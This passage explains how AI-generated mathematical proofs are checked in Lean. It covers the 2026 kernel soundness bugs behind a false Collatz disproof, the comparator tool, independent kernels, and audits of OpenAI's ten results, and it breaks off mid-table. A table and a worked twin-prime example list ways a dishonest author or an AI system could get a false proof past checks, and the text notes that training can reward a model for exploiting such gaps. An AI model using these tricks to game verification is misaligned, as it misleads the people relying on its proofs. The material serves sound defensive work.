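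A Lean result counts only if the translation passes a faithfulness test. A model rates how well the formal statement preserves the hypotheses (P), the conclusion (C) and the overall meaning (W), each from 0 to 1, and the score is √(P · C) · W. A translation that loses one of two necessary hypotheses but is otherwise perfect scores √0.5, or about 0.71. If the score is too low, the system revises the statement, and if that fails, it marks the check inconclusive.

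Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 proofs of olympiad-style problems, written by GPT-4o, in which experts had marked the first wrong step. The system had to name that step or call the proof correct. All the versions below used GPT-5.4:

| Version | Verdicts that matched the experts' |
|---|---|
| One reading of the whole proof | 72.3% |
| Small steps, no formal checks | 73.4% |
| Full system with a looser faithfulness test | 70.9% |
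| Original steps instead of small ones | 60.9% |
| Full system | 81.4% |

The formal checks helped only when the system screened the translations strictly. With looser screening, the results were worse than with no formal checks. Even in the full system, Lean checks only part of the proof. A computer algebra program checks the purely numerical claims, and a language model makes the final decision when the checks find no error, so a verdict of "correct" does not mean that a kernel has checked the whole proof.

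*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean earlier in the process, to produce training data for models that evaluate written proofs. It pairs each small step of a Lean proof with a plain-language explanation of exactly that step.

### Theoria and judgment without a kernel

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, do not use a kernel. A model rewrites a solution as a series of states, each listing what has been established so far and what remains to be found. Every change from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Other models judge whether the justification covers the entire change. If they accept every step, the system certifies the answer. Otherwise it tries to repair the argument, and declines to answer if the repairs fail.

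This format is meant to expose hidden premises. For example, an argument might infer y = 1 from xy = x. The step requires x ≠ 0, so that condition must already be in the state or be added with its own justification. A good judge should notice if the condition is missing, but the judges are language models and can miss it.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) presents Euclid's proof in this format, in 16 steps. The first step adds assumption H, which stays in the state until the last step replaces everything with the conclusion. One judge rejected step 2 because the step shortened the label "Assumption H (for contradiction)" to "Assumption H". Another model, which filters out pedantic objections, overruled the rejection.

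Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 expert-level questions, mostly in mathematics. It certified 105 answers, of which 96 (91.4%) matched the answer key. The model that produced the answers got 83.8% of all 185 right. Two models that only rated their confidence in each answer did about as well as Theoria, with 97 and 98 correct among the 105 answers each rated highest. The three methods often failed on different questions, and accepting an answer when at least two of them agreed gave 102 correct answers out of 109.

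Theoria did better at finding errors planted in written arguments. The test used 95 machine-generated proofs with one error each. The same model, GPT-5.5, judged them step by step in Theoria's format and also as a whole:

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught by Theoria | Caught by judging the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 | 20 |
| Invented citation | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Arithmetic error | 20 | 19 | 19 |
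| Misapplied theorem | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 95 | 90 | 79 |

As Saldivar and Slivinski predicted, the gain comes from catching hidden premises and invented citations, which the format makes easier to see. But a wrong number is just as visible in ordinary prose. These errors weren't designed to fool Theoria's judges, so the results may overstate how well the judges would catch errors from a model trained to get past them.

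### When certification is worth the expense

Gupta and colleagues ran the same system with smaller open models. On one configuration, the results were:

| Questions | First answers correct | Share certified | Certified answers correct | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% | 0.65 |
| AIME 2025 | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% | 0.58 |
| MATH | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% | 5.7 |

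The last column is calculated from the others. On GPQA, answering all 300 attempts gives 169 right answers and 131 wrong ones, while certification leaves 92 right and 13 wrong, so it loses 77 right answers and avoids 118 wrong ones. If a refusal does no harm, certification is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than 77/118, or about 0.65, times as much harm as a right answer does good. On MATH, where the model is nearly always right, that threshold is 5.7.

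These figures do not account for the amount of computation used. The system wrote an average of 44,761 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) per GPQA question, about eight and a half times as many as a single solution. Generating eight solutions and answering only when all eight agree takes roughly the same output. This method answered 35 questions and got 29 right, or 82.9%. Certification's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so the test does not show which method is more accurate. With 30 solutions per question, at 1.57 times the system's total token use, voting answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right.

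A refusal is often weak evidence about the argument. In a separate run on 100 questions, 88 finished, and in 52 of these the system never produced a valid record for the judges to read. In the wider study, judges raised 4,547 objections, 44% of which concerned hidden premises.

A correct answer does not guarantee a valid argument either. Two larger models examined the 105 certified GPQA arguments without seeing the answer key. They accepted between 61.0% and 67.6% of them, depending on how their verdicts are combined, although 87.6% had the right answer. The two models saw abridged records and may have been wrong, and no person or kernel checked the same arguments. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Lean to check some of them.

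On this evidence, certification makes sense when the model is often wrong, mistakes have serious consequences and refusals are acceptable. When only the final answer matters, voting is simpler. The step-by-step record is useful mainly to someone who wants to inspect the argument.

### How step failures add up

The longer a proof is, the more reliably a system must handle each step. Suppose a system translates and proves each step of a correct proof with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that every step passes is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, for a 100-step proof and about 0.00004 for a 1,000-step proof. To have an even chance of passing all 1,000 steps, the system would need a success rate of about 99.93% per step.

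A check can still be useful when some steps fail. At a success rate of 99% per step, a 1,000-step proof leaves ten steps undecided on average, and a person can read those. StepProof lets the user put such a step on hold and continue as if it were proved. As with `sorry`, the result then depends on the steps left open.

StepProof's results suggest that repeated attempts at a step are far from independent, which limits how much retrying helps. In 79.6% of the solutions, no step passed on the first attempt. Ten independent attempts would have reduced this to about 10%, but the actual figure after ten attempts was 50.5%. If attempts were independent, a second attempt would raise the success rate per step from 0.99 to 0.9999, and the chance of passing all 1,000 steps to about 90%. But some sentences fail however often the model tries. If only 0.2% of steps were of this kind, a 1,000-step proof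 would have at most a 14% chance of passing completely.

Retries can also make a wrong step more likely to pass, because each new translation is another chance to produce a different claim that happens to be provable. If this happens in 2% of attempts, ten attempts raise the risk to about 18%. Checking whether each translation matches the original step lowers the risk, but a model usually does that check too.

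Failures also tend to cluster, which makes a complete pass more likely than if steps failed independently. If steps pass or fail together in blocks of ten, 1,000 steps behave like 100 independent ones, and the chance of a complete pass is again 37%. In StepProof's first attempts, at least one step passed in only 20.4% of the solutions, so the first step passed at most that often. If later steps had passed independently at the same rate, only about 0.2% of four-step solutions would have passed completely, far below the observed 6.1%. But clustered failures are harder to fix by retrying, since they may have a common cause, such as a definition missing from the library.

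Reusing lemmas reduces the number of steps to check. Suppose a 1,000-step proof repeats the same ten-step argument in 90 places and has 100 other steps. If the system proves that argument once as a lemma, it has to check the lemma's ten steps, its 90 uses and the 100 other steps. If each check has a 99% chance of passing, the chance that all 200 pass is about 13%, compared with 0.004% for the original 1,000. The uses are also likely to be easier to check than the original steps, since the prover only has to confirm that the lemma applies. But all 90 uses depend on one translation of the lemma, and if that translation omits a case they need, they will all fail.

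## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted

StepProof and Hermes use a kernel because a language model's judgment of a proof can be wrong. But a kernel is also a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A week-old version of nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust, also accepted it.

The conjecture is almost a century old and concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number. If the number is even, divide it by 2, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Then do the same with the result. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

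### From the disproof to the fix

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a repository containing an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof, and reported the problem as issue 14576. Lean's developers posted a fix about an hour later and released it the same day in Lean 4.32.2. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a postmortem on 1 August. The forum user skybrian quotes much of it in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

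A proof of `False` is worse than a wrong answer to one question, because it proves every other statement too:

```lean
theorem anything (p : Prop) (h : False) : p := h.elim
```

Lean has no rule for constructing a proof of `False`, so a proof by cases on `h : False` is complete without checking any cases. If a bug supplies `h`, this line can prove either the Collatz conjecture or its negation.

The bug was in how the kernel checked declarations of new types, such as lists or trees. For some complicated types, the kernel replaced part of the declaration with a simpler version and checked only that version. The simpler version could omit a piece of the original, which was then never type-checked. Someone could put an ill-formed expression in that piece and make the kernel accept a proof of `False`.

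De Moura describes this as a mistake in Lean's implementation, not in its logic. The part of Lean that processes ordinary source text checks the missing piece, so a normal definition would have produced an error. Exploiting the bug required a metaprogram, which is a Lean program that builds a declaration and passes it directly to the kernel. An auditor cannot simply ban metaprograms, because tactics are metaprograms too.

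Lean's kernel is exposed to such mistakes because it handles declarations of new types itself. In HOL Light, a program outside the kernel builds each new type from simpler ones and proves its properties by ordinary inferences, so a mistake in that program cannot produce a false theorem. However, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the false disproof, points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle.

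Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* describes how this bug leads to a proof of `False` that uses no axioms. Checking the axioms therefore would not have exposed the bug, though it did expose the September 2026 false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

VulnCheck's security advisory, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, lists every version of Lean before 4.32.2 as affected. It rates the bug's severity at 6.8, or "medium", with a high impact on data integrity, which is what matters for a proof checker, and none on confidentiality. The bug gave no reason to discard the existing library, Mathlib, which a corrected kernel still accepts, according to results on Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests Lean checkers.

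### The bug fixed six days earlier

Lean's developers had already released a fix on 22 July for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This bug could also make the kernel accept a proof of `False`. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that exploiting it required running a hostile metaprogram in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already has cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug gave attackers no new capability.

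Anyone checking a proof from an untrusted author should therefore export it as data and replay it in a separate process, as `comparator` does. This protects against the bug fixed on 22 July but not against issue 14576, where the exported data still contains the faulty declaration. A fresh copy of the kernel reads the declaration, skips the same piece and accepts it again.

| | Fixed in Lean 4.32.1 | Fixed in Lean 4.32.2 |
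|---|---|---|
| Release date | 22 July | 28 July |
| Result | proof of `False` | proof of `False` |
| Works after export to a separate process | no | yes |
| Affects `comparator` with Lean's own kernel | no | yes |

The developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists twelve corrections and improvements, including the two from July. Five fixed soundness bugs and a sixth fixed a possible one. Only two of the five, issue 14576 and one other, affected `comparator`. The remaining six made the kernel stricter but didn't fix any known way to prove something false.

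### What each layer of checking can catch

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether someone has really disproved the Collatz conjecture. The auditor first writes the statement in a trusted file:

```lean
import Mathlib

def step (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

theorem collatz_false :
    ¬ ∀ n : Nat, 0 < n → ∃ k : Nat, step^[k] n = 1 := sorry
```

Here `step^[k] n` means the result of applying `step` to n, k times in a row. The author of the supposed disproof has to supply a second file with a real proof in place of `sorry`. A dishonest author, or an AI system that has learned to get past the checks, could try several tricks:

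| Trick | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Leave `sorry` in a lemma | axiom list |
| Declare a convenient axiom | axiom list |
| Change `3 * n + 1` to `3 * n` | comparison with the trusted statement |
| Add a theorem without sending it to the kernel | replay |
| Supply a corrupted compiled file | export in a sandbox, followed by replay |
| Use a kernel bug that requires hostile code in the kernel's process | replay in a separate process |
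| Use a kernel bug that survives export | a second kernel without a matching bug |

The third trick changes the definition of `step` so that the theorem is true. Starting from 3, the altered procedure gives 9, 27, 81 and so on. These numbers are all odd and keep growing, so they never reach 1. A kernel would rightly accept the proof, and the axiom list would look normal. A reader can tell that the theorem is about a different procedure only by comparing `step` with its original definition.

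The simplest checks may be enough when contributors trust each other. In a May 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Yury Kudryashov said that Mathlib relied on Lean's warning about `sorry` and that its reviewers would reject any contribution containing an `axiom` command. Someone could hide an axiom in a metaprogram, but reviewers read those too. Kudryashov thought this worked well until someone deliberately tried to fool the reviewers.

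The same discussion concerned a flawed proof from the AI company DeepSeek. Kudryashov suspected that DeepSeek had not run the final proof through Lean's normal compilation process, which he thought would have exposed the flaw. Such omissions matter more when a company trains a model to prove theorems, because training often rewards any proof that the checks accept. A model that exploits a gap in those checks by chance can learn to do it again, even if no one intended it to cheat.

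`lean4checker` replays Lean's compiled files as an additional check. According to the Lean Language Reference, this catches metaprograms that add unchecked theorems, as well as errors that arise when Lean processes proofs in parallel or imports files. But it does not validate the format of these files, so an attacker can supply a malformed one. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, a discussion thread begun by Breitner (2026), Jason Rute adds that `lean4checker` does not check axioms or detect that an author has removed the theorem meant to be proved.

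SafeVerify, which builds on the code of `lean4checker`, addresses those two gaps. It takes two compiled files, one with the required statements and one with the proofs. According to Reservoir, it checks that the second file proves the statements in the first, replays that file and allows only the three standard axioms. But it still works directly with compiled files. In January 2026, Rute mentioned exploits by James Hanson that worked against SafeVerify but not against `comparator`.

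### How `comparator` works

In another May 2025 exchange in the Zulip Chat Archive, Rute called for a tool that people could trust to check AI-generated proofs, proofs submitted for prize money, and very large libraries. He wanted Lean's developers to treat any failure of the tool as seriously as a bug in the kernel. `comparator` now fills that role. The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, wrote it to judge proofs by language models in the AI Mathematical Olympiad competitions.

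Reservoir's *Comparator* sets out the procedure. The trusted file is called `Challenge` and the submitted one `Solution`.

1. `comparator` compiles `Challenge` in a sandbox, which limits what a program can change on the computer.
2. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports the compiled result in a format that other checkers can read.
3. `comparator` repeats both steps for `Solution`.
4. It compares the required theorem in the two exports, along with every definition that its statement uses.
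5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It replays the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user asks for it, through nanoda.

Step 4 would reject the altered version of `step`. The export in step 2 protects against malformed compiled files. Lean loads those files straight into memory, where bad data could do damage, so `comparator` never loads them itself. A malformed file that took control of the exporter could only produce a misleading export, which would still have to pass the remaining steps.

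These guarantees hold only if the sandbox works and everything that `Challenge` imports is trustworthy. They also assume that the user has not compiled `Solution` beforehand, because `Solution` could have changed `Challenge` during compilation. Lean's kernel must also be correct. With nanoda switched on, only one of the two kernels has to be correct, but both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of nanoda accepted Kumar's file.

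`comparator` is also less helpful when a challenge lets the author fill in a definition. Suppose the trusted file leaves a proposition blank and requires a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to it. The author is meant to fill in "true" or "false", but could instead fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. `comparator` would accept this, so the instructions require another check, possibly by a person, of every definition the author supplies.

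### When one file fools two kernels

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately from Lean's kernel and in a different language, so the two programs are unlikely to contain all the same mistakes. This is the main argument for using both. De Moura had written in March 2026 that some independent kernel had caught every bug.

The July case supports this only in part. nanoda did not have the same bug as Lean's kernel, because it checked the part of the declaration that Lean's kernel skipped. However, older versions of nanoda lacked a different check, so they wrongly accepted an expression that Kumar's file contained in that same part.

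Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available about a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. A user with the latest nanoda would therefore have seen it reject the disproof. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that users have to keep both programs up to date.

Most pairs of bugs are harder to combine. A file passes only if both kernels accept everything in it. If an attacker put two false proofs in one file, one for each bug, nanoda would reject the proof that exploited Lean's bug, and Lean's kernel would reject the other. The July bug was unusually easy to combine with another because Lean's kernel did not check one place at all, so an attacker could fill it with whatever the other checker would wrongly accept. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns about this and recommends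 updating nanoda along with Lean.

According to skybrian's excerpts, Kumar believes the two bugs came to light so close together by coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that models had simply become good enough to find the bug in Lean's kernel.

More bugs followed in August. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes a false proof that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted, this time because of the same bug. Lean's kernel could misjudge whether an expression was a proposition. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, did not have this bug.

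Another problem came from the way Lean's kernel stored the results of its comparisons. After finding that a equals b and b equals c, it accepted that a equals c, even if a direct comparison of a and c would have failed. The result of a comparison could therefore depend on which comparisons came before it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the problem using the company's internal models and reported it. An OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits, both of which nanoda rejected.

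| Bug in Lean's kernel or runtime | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a declaration escaped checking (July) | unaffected, though an older version accepted Kumar's file because of another bug | affected |
| Misjudged whether an expression was a proposition (August) | accepted the false proof | believed unaffected |
| Comparisons depended on their order (August) | rejected both exploits | not reported |
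| Memory corruption (August) | unaffected | not reported |

For each bug in the table, the current version of at least one other kernel rejected the false proof or probably would have. This is encouraging, but the record could be missing mistakes common to all the checkers, because people often notice a bug when two checkers disagree.

### Why separate checkers share mistakes

Checkers that share code can share mistakes. The July bug affected Lean4Lean because its treatment of new types is ported from Lean's kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation" for this reason.

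Even separately written checkers may share supporting software. The memory bug in the table was in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could have used the bug to obtain a proof of `False`. Checkers written in Lean normally use that runtime, but nanoda does not. Lean's kernel also uses GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, and bugs in older versions of GMP could lead to wrong results. A checker that does its arithmetic another way would catch those errors.

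Mistakes can also spread without shared software. Lean has no complete specification of what a kernel should accept, and Breitner observes in his thread that people have little to consult except the official kernel. A developer who is unsure about a detail will probably look there, and may copy a mistake.

*Lean4Lean* is also an attempt to prove a kernel correct, which does not depend on a second checker. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports a correctness proof for parts of the kernel, and work on that proof had already uncovered one soundness bug. The July bug lets a kernel accept a proof of `False`, so nobody could have completed a correctness proof for the affected code without finding it. Until such a proof covers the whole kernel, Lean4Lean can have the same bugs as the program it came from.

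How much a second kernel helps also depends on where the errors come from. Suppose one proof in 10,000 contains an accidental error that Lean's kernel misses, and the same is true of nanoda. If the two kernels fail independently, only about one proof in 100 million contains an accidental error that both miss. A second kernel therefore adds a great deal of protection against accidental errors for little extra effort.

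That calculation does not apply to someone looking for a file that both kernels accept. If such a file exists, the only protection is the time it takes to find, however rare it is among ordinary proofs. The searches of 2026 suggest that AI systems are shortening that time. Hulin, Kumar and Selsam all used them, and Trail of Bits found the fault behind September's false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. An extra kernel still makes an attacker's task harder, because the same file must satisfy one more program. It helps most if its developers fix bugs quickly and it has little in common with the other kernels.

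A library of old proofs also needs to be checked again after each fix to a checker, because a false proof that passed every available checker in June might fail in August.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 to test checkers on a common set of exported proofs, some valid and some deliberately wrong. In February the site had five checkers, including a small kernel Breitner wrote. Writing the tests had already exposed problems in two checkers, nanoda and Lean4Lean.

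By late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena had 36 entries, written in languages including COBOL, Fortran and TeX. Several were versions of the same program, so there were fewer than 36 independent checkers. The tests consisted of 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 unusual cases in which either answer was acceptable.

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted | Time to check Mathlib |
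|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4.35.0 | C++ | 97 | 150 | 33.7 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148 | 16.0 minutes |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 97 | 143 | 40.3 minutes |
| nano-lean | Rust | 97 | 150 | 1.1 minutes |
| rpylean | Python | 93 | 148 | 1.6 minutes |

The times are calculated from the number of processor instructions so that results from different computers are comparable. By this measure, a second check of Mathlib takes less than an hour with any of these programs. Bailey says nanoda is fast partly because it only has to check finished proofs, so it can use simpler data structures than Lean's kernel.

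However, a checker's speed does not indicate its reliability. rpylean is among the fastest, but it accepted four invalid proofs. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof. Rejecting a valid proof, as Lean4Lean did seven times, is less serious because it takes up an auditor's time but does not admit a false theorem.

The invalid proofs include exploits that people have already found, so a perfect score shows that a checker handles known problems but is weaker evidence that it would handle undiscovered ones. The July bug is now one of the tests. Lean 4.28.0, which predates the fix, accepts the false proof, while the corrected kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean reject it. Of the 36 entries in late November, 31 rejected it, four gave no verdict, and one, metalean-fast, still accepted it.

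## OpenAI's ten proofs and the statements a human still has to read

Even if a kernel has no bugs, a person still has to decide whether the statement it checked is the intended theorem. On 1 August 2026, four days after Lean's developers fixed the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. Within a day, a critic claimed that one of them was wrong.

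OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes the results to an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that this figure leaves out the cost of training the model and human work. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI says that its system produced the mathematics but that the company takes responsibility for its correctness.

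### Proofs and challenge files

SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the release as a 249-page collection of manuscripts, the model's accounts of its reasoning, and a public repository of Lean proofs. The repository has the proofs in ten large files and the statements in twelve short ones, called challenge files. Each challenge file contains a headline theorem and the definitions it uses, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Anyone can run `comparator` to check the proofs against these statements.

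The proofs pass the usual checks. According to noze, the ten main files contain no `sorry`, no axioms of their own and no `native_decide`. The repository also includes settings for running `comparator` with a second kernel. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that the repository specifies Lean 4.32.0, which still has both of the kernel bugs that were fixed in late July. The second kernel is therefore useful, although an ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger either bug by accident.

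Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the proofs at 21,581,745 bytes and the challenge files at 56,901, a ratio of 379 to 1. An auditor who trusts the kernel can skip the proofs and read the challenge files, which would fill about 30 typed pages.

Those pages are hard to read, however, because they contain so many definitions. All twelve files import Mathlib, but together they add 218 definitions to support 38 theorem statements. The file on codes, which concerns how many well-separated points fit in a space, has 60 of these definitions. The file on the closest vector problem, a question about grids of points that matters in cryptography, has 40, including its own versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. The file on groups without a property called soficity has only three.

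Many people have read Mathlib's definitions and used them to prove theorems whose proofs would probably have failed if the definitions were wrong. A new definition has no such history, so a reader has to compare it with the standard one. Kallel and El Louadi argue that OpenAI should have used library definitions wherever they existed. They don't report how many of the 218 definitions have a counterpart in Mathlib, so it is unclear how much reading this would have saved.

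The repository's metadata list the review status as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about points at distance one from each other. On the day of that announcement, several mathematicians published their own version of the proof, which they had checked. Someone may have read the August statements too, but OpenAI recorded no such review in the metadata.

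### A false disproof of the twin prime conjecture

A small example shows how a bad definition gets past a kernel. The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. Suppose an AI system claims to disprove it, using its own definitions of divisibility and primes:

```lean
def Divides (d n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℕ, (n : ℚ) / d = k

def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
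  1 < p ∧ ∀ d : ℕ, Divides d p → d = 1 ∨ d = p
```

The first definition says that d divides n if the fraction n/d is a whole number. The second says that p is prime if it is greater than 1 and only 1 and p divide it. Both look like textbook definitions, but Lean sets n/0 to 0, which is a whole number. Under these definitions, 0 therefore divides everything. Since 0 is neither 1 nor p, no number is prime, and the disproof takes only a few lines:

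```lean
theorem no_primes (p : ℕ) : ¬ IsPrime p := by
  rintro ⟨hp, h⟩
  have h0 : Divides 0 p := ⟨0, by simp⟩
  rcases h 0 h0 with h1 | h1 <;> omega

theorem twin_primes_false :
    ¬ ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, N < p ∧ IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime (p + 2) := by
  intro h
  obtain ⟨p, _, hp, _⟩ := h 0
  exact no_primes p hp
```

These definitions also make "p is prime" a contradictory hypothesis, so any statement that starts with "if p is prime" becomes provable, including "if p is prime, then p is a multiple of 10".

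| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Kernel, second kernel and axiom list | nothing wrong |
| `comparator`, with these definitions in the challenge file | nothing wrong |
| Prove that 9 is not prime | succeeds |
| Prove that 7 is prime | fails |
| Prove that 0 does not divide 7 | fails |
| Prove that `IsPrime` is equivalent to Mathlib's `Nat.Prime` | fails |

The test with 9 succeeds for the wrong reason, so an auditor needs examples that should satisfy a definition as well as examples that shouldn't. Similarly, for a theorem with several hypotheses, the auditor should find one object that satisfies all of them. Proving that a definition is equivalent to one in the library is a stronger check because it covers every case, but it is possible only if the library defines the same notion.

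Now suppose the author uses `Nat.Prime` but types `p + 1` instead of `p + 2`. The definition passes every test, and the "disproof" is still provable, because one of p and p + 1 is always even. An auditor could catch the mistake by trying to prove the statement equivalent to a trusted formal version of the conjecture, but someone must first have read that version and judged it correct. Kallel and El Louadi argue that every such chain of checks ends in a human judgment, since a program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement.

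Experts can also disagree about whether a difference matters. In the formal Kepler theorem, the constant c in the error term can depend on the packing. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2017 paper by Scharf, who objected that the intended statement needs one constant for all packings. The order of the quantifiers does differ, but the bound on each packing's density is the same, because c/r approaches zero as r grows in both versions.

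### The 223 lines on Connes's conjecture

The disputed result concerns groups and their von Neumann algebras. Each element of a group gives an operator that shifts functions on the group. The group von Neumann algebra consists of all combinations of these operators and certain limits of those combinations. Two different groups can have the same algebra, but in the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that this cannot happen if one of them is countable and has two properties called ICC and property (T).

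ICC stands for "infinite conjugacy classes". A group has this property if it is infinite and every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements of the form hgh⁻¹. Property (T) concerns the ways a group can act on a Hilbert space, a space that has lengths and angles and may have infinitely many dimensions. Roughly, if the group moves some nonzero vector very slightly, it must leave some nonzero vector fixed.

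OpenAI claims that there is an infinite family of different groups that are ICC, have property (T) and have the same algebra. The challenge file has 223 lines and 22 definitions, including those of ICC, property (T), the algebra, its trace (a function that assigns a number to each operator) and the kind of isomorphism under which two algebras count as the same.

The theorem is that certain groups exist, so the main risk is that the definitions of the two properties are too loose, which could admit groups that do not refute the conjecture. A definition that is too strict only makes the theorem harder to prove. For a theorem about all objects of some kind, such as the result on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, the main risk is that the definition of the objects is too strict, so that the theorem covers too few of them, or none.

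Kallel and El Louadi found that the file defines ICC in the standard way and includes it as an explicit condition. Such a definition is short:

```lean
def IsICC (G : Type) [Group G] : Prop :=
  Infinite G ∧ ∀ g : G, g ≠ 1 →
    {x : G | ∃ h : G, x = h * g * h⁻¹}.Infinite
```

Property (T) takes more care to check. Lean sorts types into levels called universes to avoid paradoxes, and the file considers only Hilbert spaces at the same level as the group. Considering fewer spaces could make the property easier to satisfy, so the Lean proof could establish less than the intended theorem. Kallel and El Louadi leave this question to experts.

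For countable groups, a standard argument suggests the restriction is harmless. Suppose the group moves a vector v in some larger space only slightly. The group sends v to countably many vectors, and the smallest closed subspace containing them has a copy at the lowest level. Property (T) then gives a fixed nonzero vector in that copy, and therefore in the original space.

The file also requires an isomorphism that preserves the trace. This demands more than an ordinary isomorphism, so it is a safe choice.

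### The objection and the reply

According to Kallel and El Louadi, the critic claimed to have traced the entire formal proof and found that OpenAI's groups are not ICC. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted this, and others pointed to an apparent mistake in the critic's group theory. The critic's stated institution seemed to exist only as a website, and the text appeared to be machine-generated. Kallel and El Louadi take no side and say the dispute was still unresolved after four weeks.

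They say the dispute is about whether lemmas proved for one kind of group apply to the groups used in the proof, and conclude that nobody can settle this by reading the statement alone. But the kernel checks whether each lemma applies. If the ICC condition in the theorem is correct and refers to the right groups, the critic can be right only if the kernel accepted an invalid step. To assess this objection, a specialist therefore has to read the definition of ICC and the place where the theorem uses it. The other definitions take more work to check, but the objection was not about them.

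The written argument also supports OpenAI. In *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, Zhou (2026) independently found a different counterexample and explains how both work. A simpler case shows the idea. Pairs of binary digits can be added without carrying, so that 01 + 01 = 00, or by carrying from the right digit to the left, so that 01 + 01 = 10. These rules define different groups, because adding an element to itself always gives 00 under the first rule but not always under the second. Their von Neumann algebras are the same, though, since the algebra of a finite commutative group depends only on how many elements the group has.

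OpenAI's basic construction uses two infinite commutative groups that differ in a similar way. In one, adding any element to itself gives zero. The other has elements of order four, which give zero only when four copies are added together. The construction combines each group with the same group H, which acts on both so that the algebras still match. The only element of finite order in H is the identity, so the elements of order four still distinguish the two combined groups. H is also needed for ICC, because each element of a commutative group is conjugate only to itself.

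Zhou keeps the commutative group and H fixed and changes only how H acts. He describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T), contrary to the critic's claim. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives another pair. If either of these counterexamples is correct, the conjecture is false whether or not OpenAI's proof is correct.

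But neither reproduces the full claim of an infinite family. According to MathWorld, that claim also answers Sorin Popa's question of whether only finitely many ICC groups with property (T) can share an algebra. Zhou adds that specialists had come to regard Connes's original conjecture as too broad. These counterexamples do not refute a narrower version about lattices, a class of groups that come from geometry.

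### What the human audit found

Sienicki and Sienicki reviewed 18 assessments of individual chapters, collected by 27 August. The assessments varied in depth and did not necessarily come from 18 separate reviewers. Sienicki and Sienicki are not independent of this material, since they organized the project and helped assess chapter 6. They also used generative AI to help write their paper.

They sorted objections into four categories. A confirmed error requires a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a counterexample. An unresolved gap is a necessary step without enough justification. An expository omission is a missing step that a reader can restore without changing the result. "Verification incomplete" means the reviewer did not check deeply enough to reach a verdict.

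| Chapter and subject | Assessments | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sphere packing | 2 | reviewers did not rederive every estimate |
| 2. Binary and spherical codes | 2 | some parts need other specialists |
| 3. A non-sofic group | 2 | conventions and nested parameters need careful matching |
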